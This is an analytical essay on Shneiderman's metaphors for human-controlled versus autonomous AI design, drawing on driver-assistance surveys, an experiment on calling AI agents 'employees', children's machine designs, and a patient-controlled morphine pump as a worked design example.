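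The names alone do not explain this difference between Cadillac and Nissan owners. In the 2019 survey, Nissan's name was second only to Autopilot in making drivers think they could let go of the wheel, yet Nissan's owners were the most cautious of the three groups. Part of the explanation is that Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions. IIHS thought that marketing had probably also contributed, since Cadillac's commercials showed drivers clapping along to music. A name can mislead people who know nothing else about a system, but owners also learn from what the car permits and what the company advertises.

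Fatal crashes do not separate these causes either, because they show that drivers relied too much on Autopilot but not how much its name contributed. When a Tesla drove under a truck in Florida in March 2019, Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. IIHS reports the same about two earlier fatal crashes.

Drivers would also still misread the displays if the name changed. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz and asked whether its automated functions were active. Most of the untrained volunteers had trouble telling when the car had stopped steering itself. The rest received a short introduction to the dashboard symbols, which helped many of them notice, but they often could not explain why the automated steering had stopped.

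### Error checking, blame and reliance

In a 1996 experiment, Nass, Fogg and Moon tested whether the label "team" changes how people work with a computer, separately from the working arrangement. Some participants shared a team name and color with a computer, and some expected to be evaluated jointly with it. Those who expected a joint evaluation became more open to the computer's suggestions and changed their answers more often to agree with it. The team name and color had no such effect. The result does not show that teams perform better, because being open to suggestions helps only if the suggestions are good.

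In Chen and colleagues' follow-up study, participants used a language model's answers to look up facts. The machine video made them less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers, but this effect may have come from learning how a model generates text and not from the word "machine". A company that wants customers to notice contradictions might therefore do better to explain its product than to rename it.

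The most direct evidence on calling AI agents employees comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by researchers at Boston University and Boston Consulting Group's research institute. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 31% said their leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts.

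In January 2026 the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets that contained deliberate errors. Every group received the same drafts, but the researchers told one group that they came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee named ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee named Alex. The analysis covered 813 managers who finished the task and passed an attention check.

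Wiles and colleagues scored each manager's accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors the manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were real errors. Managers could also request another review, and they divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system. The table compares the "AI employee" label with the "AI tool" label.

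| Effect of saying "AI employee" instead of "AI tool" | All managers | Managers whose companies list AI agents on their charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | −0.004 | −0.069 |
| Requests for another review | +3 percentage points | +22 percentage points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −2 points | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3 points | +8 points |

None of the effects across all managers was statistically significant. Among managers whose companies already listed AI agents, accuracy was about 16% lower than under the "tool" label. The "human employee" label did not produce the same pattern, so the word "employee" itself does not seem to be the cause. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the label matters when managers' companies already treat AI agents as members of the organization.

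There are reasons for caution about this explanation. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such companies, there were only about 190 of them, or some 60 for each label. The difference between these managers and the rest was significant at the usual 5% level for accuracy and for requests for another review, but only at the 10% level for responsibility. In *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, Bedard (2026) registered the experiment before it began. But the public registration does not mention this subgroup, and the detailed analysis plan is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers had planned the comparison.

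The texts differed in more than the label. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and used it to draft the documents. Managers in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and appeared on the department's organizational chart. People might check a familiar assistant's work less carefully than a new one's, whatever its title.

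Wiles and colleagues interpret the additional requests for review as a sign that managers relied on others instead of checking for themselves. But managers earned a bonus if they asked for another review after catching fewer than half of the errors, and paid a penalty if they asked after catching most of them. On average they caught only about 40%, so asking was often the right decision. Among managers whose companies listed AI agents, the "AI employee" label increased how often requests matched performance by about 17 percentage points. With the label, these managers checked less well but seem to have known better when they needed help.

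The 18% drop in the number of errors identified appeared only in the subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that the differences across the whole sample were insignificant. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, presents the drop as a finding from more than 1,200 managers, which is the size of the whole survey.

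Krass also describes an interview with a manager whose company had named its AI agent Kevin. When something went wrong, people there would say, "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Even a harmless nickname could lead people to question the agent instead of those who deployed it. Calling the agent a tool does not fully prevent this. In the experiment, managers whose companies listed AI agents assigned about 19 of the 100 points to the AI system even when they had read that it was a tool.

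Companies that list AI agents as employees complicate Shneiderman's separation of users from designers. A manager who reviews the budget of an agent called ALEX-3 is a user, but the executive who put ALEX-3 on the organization chart has helped design the manager's job. Wiles and colleagues imagine an agent named Heath Ledger that checks invoices and drafts approval memos but cannot release payments until a manager signs off. Shneiderman could call the same software a supertool. Wiles and colleagues recommend making a particular person answerable for each agent and setting minimum standards for reviewing its work, and a company could do both without changing the agent's name.

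## Where the contrasts blur, with one product designed under each pair

The invoice-checking agent can be both an employee on a company's chart and a supertool, because the chart shows how it works with the staff and "supertool" refers to who steers it. Shneiderman's four pairs also cover different things: who takes the initiative, what the working relationship is, where the assurance of safety comes from, and what form the machine has.

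Existing machines mix features from both sides of the contrasts. A robotaxi takes the initiative in nearly everything but looks like a car. A humanoid robot steered by a remote employee looks like a companion but works as a tele-bot. Coding agents choose most of their own steps, while a programmer decides whether to accept the result. A Mars rover avoids rocks by itself but has a control room on Earth.

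### Overlaps in the literature

Shneiderman has classified the implanted pacemaker in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. In his 2020 draft, he grouped it with airbags under high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. In slides for a National Academy of Sciences workshop in July 2021, he presented it as an active appliance, one of his four human-controlled designs.

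Both placements make sense because human control of a pacemaker depends on who is controlling what, and when. A basic pacemaker set to 60 beats a minute waits one second after each heartbeat and sends an electrical pulse if the heart has not beaten again by then. The patient has no say in this. At a checkup, a clinician can read the device's records and change the rate, as a cook changes the temperature of an oven. Human control is very low from beat to beat but considerable from one checkup to the next. A machine can therefore belong to the human-controlled family and still sit low on the chart's control axis, so choosing "active appliance" does not by itself give anyone much control.

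The Bloomberg Terminal has two classifications as well. Shneiderman's slides call it a supertool, but his 2021 essay lists it with transportation management centers and the control rooms for the Mars rovers, as a prototype for more advanced systems. A rover can be a tele-bot and its control room a control center, but the Terminal is a single product. It fits only half of the definition of a control center, because it shows traders the state of the market but does not let them override it.

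Angelique Taylor, who designs robotic systems for hospitals, blurred the terms further in her review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology by using "supertools" for the whole human-controlled column, including tele-bots and control centers. She then disagreed with Shneiderman's advice to use supertools instead of robots, arguing that some work needs a machine with a body, such as the da Vinci surgical system. But da Vinci is his own model of a tele-bot, so they agree on this point. Taylor also disputed his claim that computers can't be partners. Da Vinci does little to settle that dispute because its instruments move only as the surgeon moves them.

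Shneiderman made this misreading easy by hoping that users would value tele-bots "as supertools". The HFES reviewer drew the line between supertools and appliances differently, listing decision-support software with thermostats and ovens as an example of an appliance, though software that helps a person decide fits more naturally among supertools.

In the review published in January 2026, Xu tries to connect the metaphors to the two-axis chart. Xu places supertools and control centers in the target region, where automation and human control are both high. Xu assigns active appliances to standardized tasks, and tele-bots to high-stakes situations where a person has to stay involved. The mapping is uneven because it sorts two of the metaphors by their position on the chart, one by the kind of task, and one by the stakes.

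The 2020 draft gives dishwashers and ovens as examples of high human control with high automation, since people can stop the dishwasher to add a plate or switch the oven from baking to broiling. Yet washing dishes also seems to fit the lower right of the chart, where human control is low and the draft places well-understood, predictable tasks. Shneiderman's chart puts the elevator at the upper right as well, while Xu describes it as an active appliance. Elsewhere in the review, Xu uses washing machines and elevators as examples of automated systems without AI, so by Xu's account two standard illustrations of a metaphor for AI design are not AI products.

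Xu also reproduces a chart from Shneiderman's book that describes each metaphor in a few phrases. It lists linguistic ability under intelligent agents and natural language under teammates, so a program that converses could be either. The chart describes social robots by their human-like or animal-like features and their emotional intelligence, and active appliances as cheap, reliable, easy to use and widely sold. These descriptions are compatible, because a humanoid could in principle have all four appliance traits, although none does yet.

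Xu accepts social robots and teammates as long as people keep the final authority. This condition makes sense only if authority is separate from the metaphor, and designers should probably treat the two separately.

### Ten machines designed by children

Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024) applied all four pairs to the same set of designs in *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines*, so we can see how often the answers go together. They worked with ten children aged 8 to 13 and nine adults in a design group at the University of Maryland, where Shneiderman taught. A teachable machine is one that its user trains with examples. The children had trained image classifiers in two earlier sessions, one in a museum.

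In the third session, each child worked with an adult to invent a machine for a problem the child chose. They filled in a large storyboard with sections on what the machine would take in and produce, how to train it, what mistakes it might make and how it would recover. One researcher then sorted the ideas by Shneiderman's pairs and refined the sorting with a second researcher. The table shows the four separate classifications side by side.

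| Machine | Initiative | Working relationship | Assurance | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian's robot security guard | Intelligent agent | Teammate | Assured autonomy | Social robot |
| Alan's wall-mounted emotion detector | Both | Closer to tele-bot | Control center | Social robot |
| Brian's glasses that solve math problems | Both | Closer to tele-bot | Control center | Active appliance |
| Nancy's portable food maker | Supertool | Closer to tele-bot | Assured autonomy | Active appliance |
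| The other six machines | Supertool | Closer to tele-bot | Control center | Active appliance |

Seven of the ten machines stay within one family, so the answers tend to go together. The other three mix answers from both families. Nancy's machine, for example, does nothing until she puts in the ingredients and asks for spaghetti, but she expected it to do all the cooking without supervision. It leaves the initiative to her but has to provide the assurance itself.

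Some of the classifications are questionable. Dwivedi and colleagues found features of an intelligent agent in Brian's glasses mainly because he insisted that they would never make a mistake. That belief concerns reliability rather than who takes the initiative, and the glasses answer when he looks at a problem or whispers it. Classifying Alan's detector as a mixture is also doubtful, because the researchers first describe both it and Brian's glasses as agent and supertool, but later write that only Brian's glasses were both.

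The researchers also counted some machines that act unprompted as supertools. Kevin's home-security system opens the kitchen windows when he tells it to or when it detects smoke. Penny's bracelet for cheerleaders senses a fall and inflates a mat. The researchers treated the bracelet as a tele-bot because it extends human perception, although it has no operator and a fall is too short for anyone to steer the mat.

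The fourth pair, social robots and active appliances, raises a similar problem. Alan's detector is a box on a wall, but the researchers saw it as a social robot because it recognizes emotions. When Alan is sad, it would call his mother and leave the comforting to her. Another child named her light controller Claude but gave it no human-like shape, and the researchers classed it as an active appliance.

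Adrian's robot is the only machine that falls on the autonomous side of every contrast. He wanted it to have a mind of its own so he would not have to keep correcting it. He then worried it might turn against him, because he imagined it as a large robot with rocket launchers.

The children's general preference for human control is weak evidence about what people want. There were only ten children, and the storyboard gave the user a supervisory role by requiring each child to explain how a person would train the machine and deal with its errors. The study also ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and children used to conversational software might design differently. The study does show that even careful readers who apply the four pairs to simple machines find mixtures, and that they sometimes use one pair's definition to judge a machine on another.

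### The pain pump and its limits

The patient-controlled pain relief device is a better test than the children's inventions because hospitals have used it for decades and know how it can fail. A small bedside pump holds an opioid such as morphine, and the patient squeezes a trigger to receive a dose through a vein. Shneiderman mentions its use in severe cancer and in hospices, and notes particular dangers with young and old patients.

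In his June 2021 slides, Shneiderman called his four versions of the device the morphine drip bag, the automatic dispenser, the patient-guided dispenser and the "patient-guided & clinician-monitored system". The fourth name, for the version with machine learning, is an improvement because it includes both groups of people who have control.

The hand-triggered version has a lockout between doses and a cap on the total. Shneiderman's lockouts range from 6 minutes, which allows at most 10 doses an hour, to 10 minutes, which allows at most 6.

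Suppose each dose is 1 milligram of morphine and the cap is 30 milligrams in any 4 hours. With a 10-minute lockout between doses, a patient who pressed as often as allowed would get 24 milligrams in 4 hours, so the cap would never apply. With a 6-minute lockout, she would reach the cap in just under 3 hours and then wait more than an hour for the next dose.

The clinical article that Shneiderman cites dates from 2001, but Jeffrey Grass's widely used 2005 review in *Anesthesia & Analgesia* gives the same lockout range for morphine, with doses of 1 to 2 milligrams. Other opioids act at different speeds and need different settings, and clinicians adjust the settings for each patient, so these figures are typical starting points and not safety guarantees. Morphine generally takes longer than 6 minutes to reach its full effect, so a patient can take a second dose before she has felt all of the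 first.

The patient's need to press the button is a safeguard. As the drug makes her drowsy, she stops pressing, and the doses stop before her breathing slows dangerously. A relative who presses the button for a sleeping patient removes this protection, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about the practice in 2004. A continuous background infusion keeps running when the patient falls asleep, so the American Pain Society's 2016 guideline on pain after surgery advised against routinely adding one for adults who are not used to opioids.

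Patients who control their own doses also seem to get somewhat better pain relief. In a 2015 Cochrane review, Ewan McNicol and colleagues combined 49 trials that compared these pumps with opioids given by staff. Patients with the pumps rated their pain about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale over the first day. They also used somewhat more of the drug and had more itching. The difference in pain is modest, and part of it may come from not having to wait for a nurse.

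### Eight versions of the pump

The pump used by a woman on the first night after a knee replacement could follow any of the eight metaphors, and each would change a different part of her care.

If the morphine pump were an intelligent agent, it would decide when the patient needed a dose. After a day it might learn that her pain rises during physiotherapy at ten o'clock, and give her morphine shortly beforehand. It would have to estimate her pain and detect drowsiness reliably, because she would no longer press a button for each dose.

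If the pump were a supertool, she would still decide when to press, and a screen would help her choose the moment. It could show the doses she has received, the minutes until the next one is available and a rough curve of how the last one will wear off. She could then see that a dose fifteen minutes before physiotherapy would help more than one in the middle of it. The disadvantage is that at night she has to wake up in pain before she can ask for relief. The agent could spare her this only by giving her an opioid while she sleeps, which is the danger the button prevents.

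Shneiderman's machine-learning version falls between the two, because the initiative is the patient's but the software chooses the dose.

How the pump works with the nurse is a separate design choice. Such pumps commonly record every press, including those during the lockout. If the woman pressed 20 times in an hour and received 6 doses, she might need a larger dose, or she might not understand how the button works. A pump designed as a teammate would alert the nurse to the difference, suggest that someone talk to the patient, and warn if a blocked tube kept it from continuing.

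A pump designed as a tele-bot would have an operator, perhaps a nurse on the hospital's pain team, who could see the patient's breathing and record of presses from another floor and lengthen the lockout or reduce the dose. The designer would have to make clear which nurse was in charge of the pump at any time, and decide what the pump should do if the connection failed. It could stop, which is safe for the patient's breathing but leaves the patient in pain, or keep to the last approved settings. An alert about unmet presses would be useful in either the tele-bot or the teammate design. The two differ only if the teammate pump may change the dose on its own while the nurse is busy.

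The next contrast is the source of assurance. Under assured autonomy, engineers would begin with exact requirements, for example that the pump never delivers a dose during the lockout, never exceeds the cap, and never delivers a dose when the patient is breathing too slowly. They could prove that the software meets the first two, which involve only a clock and a running total, but they would still have to test the motor that pushes the drug. The breathing requirement depends on a sensor that can slip off a finger, so they would need clinical data and a rule that stops the doses when the signal disappears. They would also have to state which patients the evidence covers. If the trials excluded people with sleep apnea, whose breathing already pauses at night, there would be no assurance that the pump is safe for them.

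Shneiderman's machine-learning version relies on a hospital control center instead. Its staff would watch the pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, review audit trails and collect data for the next generation of pumps. His 2021 slides show a picture of the hospital control center at Johns Hopkins after the pain-control chart.

If 300 pumps each raise an alert once every 4 hours, the center receives 75 alerts an hour. At 3 minutes each, these take 225 minutes of work, so the center needs at least four people handling alerts full-time, and alerts that arrive together will still have to wait. A patient who has nearly stopped breathing cannot wait, so the pump needs an automatic stop even if the center is well staffed. Some hospital pumps can already pause when a monitor detects slow breathing.

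The pump's form affects what the patient tells it. As a social robot, it might be a small figure on the bedside table that asks in a gentle voice how she is feeling. A shy patient might tell it more than she would tell a hurried nurse. But people in Nass's experiments rated a computer more kindly when they gave the ratings on that same computer. The patient might likewise understate her pain to a friendly pump and receive too little morphine. Because the pump seemed attentive, she might also assume it was monitoring her breathing when it was only asking questions.

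As an active appliance, the pump would be a plain box on a pole with a button on a cord. A clinician would choose the settings, and the patient would only request doses within them. Feedback is a difficult choice even in this design. Shneiderman's principles call for acknowledging every action and displaying the machine's state, so a light could show when the next dose was available. But a light that comes on every 8 minutes might encourage the patient to press the button even when she isn't in pain. The designer could instead acknowledge each press with a tone and leave out the light. The supertool version had the same problem, because its screen displayed the minutes until the next dose.

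### How one choice limits another

A hospital could combine several of these versions in one pump. The woman might press the button, a nurse on another floor adjust the settings, and tested software enforce the limits, all with a pump in a plain box. The manufacturer could then add a friendly face without changing the lockout, the nurse's connection or the software tests, but the staff would have to watch for patients who trusted the face too much.

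Changing who starts a dose would have much wider effects. Once the pump acts unprompted, a drowsy patient no longer prevents further doses by not requesting them, so engineers have to replace that protection with better sensors and stronger evidence. The nurse also has to be told about doses that nobody requested. Initiative therefore constrains assurance far more than form does. The table lists these dependencies, which also apply to other machines if the patient is replaced by the user and the dose by whatever the machine does.

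| Choice | What it requires elsewhere in the design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes the initiative (intelligent agent) | Strong evidence beforehand, since no request precedes a dose, and reports on what the machine did | Its form, and whether staff watch from a distance |
| The person takes the initiative (supertool) | A patient who is awake, able to press and well informed, and limits on what a request can obtain | Who sets the limits, and the machine's form |
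| The machine works as a teammate | Enough initiative to raise a problem unprompted, and a readable account of its state | Whether it has a voice or a face, and who may change the dose |
| An operator runs it as a tele-bot | A trained operator, a connection, and a tested rule for when the connection fails | Who requests a dose, and what the patient sees |
| Safety rests mainly on evidence (assured autonomy) | Actions, patients and conditions that stay within what engineers have tested | The machine's form, and whether a person or the machine starts a dose |
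| Safety rests mainly on people watching (control center) | Clear displays, good records, enough staff, and automatic stops for emergencies too fast for them | The machine's form, and whether a person or the machine starts a dose |
| The machine is a social robot | Abilities that match its manner, and a plan for what patients confide in it | Who starts a dose, and where the assurance comes from |
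| The machine is an active appliance | A task narrow enough for a few settings | Who starts each action, since a pacemaker acts by itself and a pain pump waits for a press |
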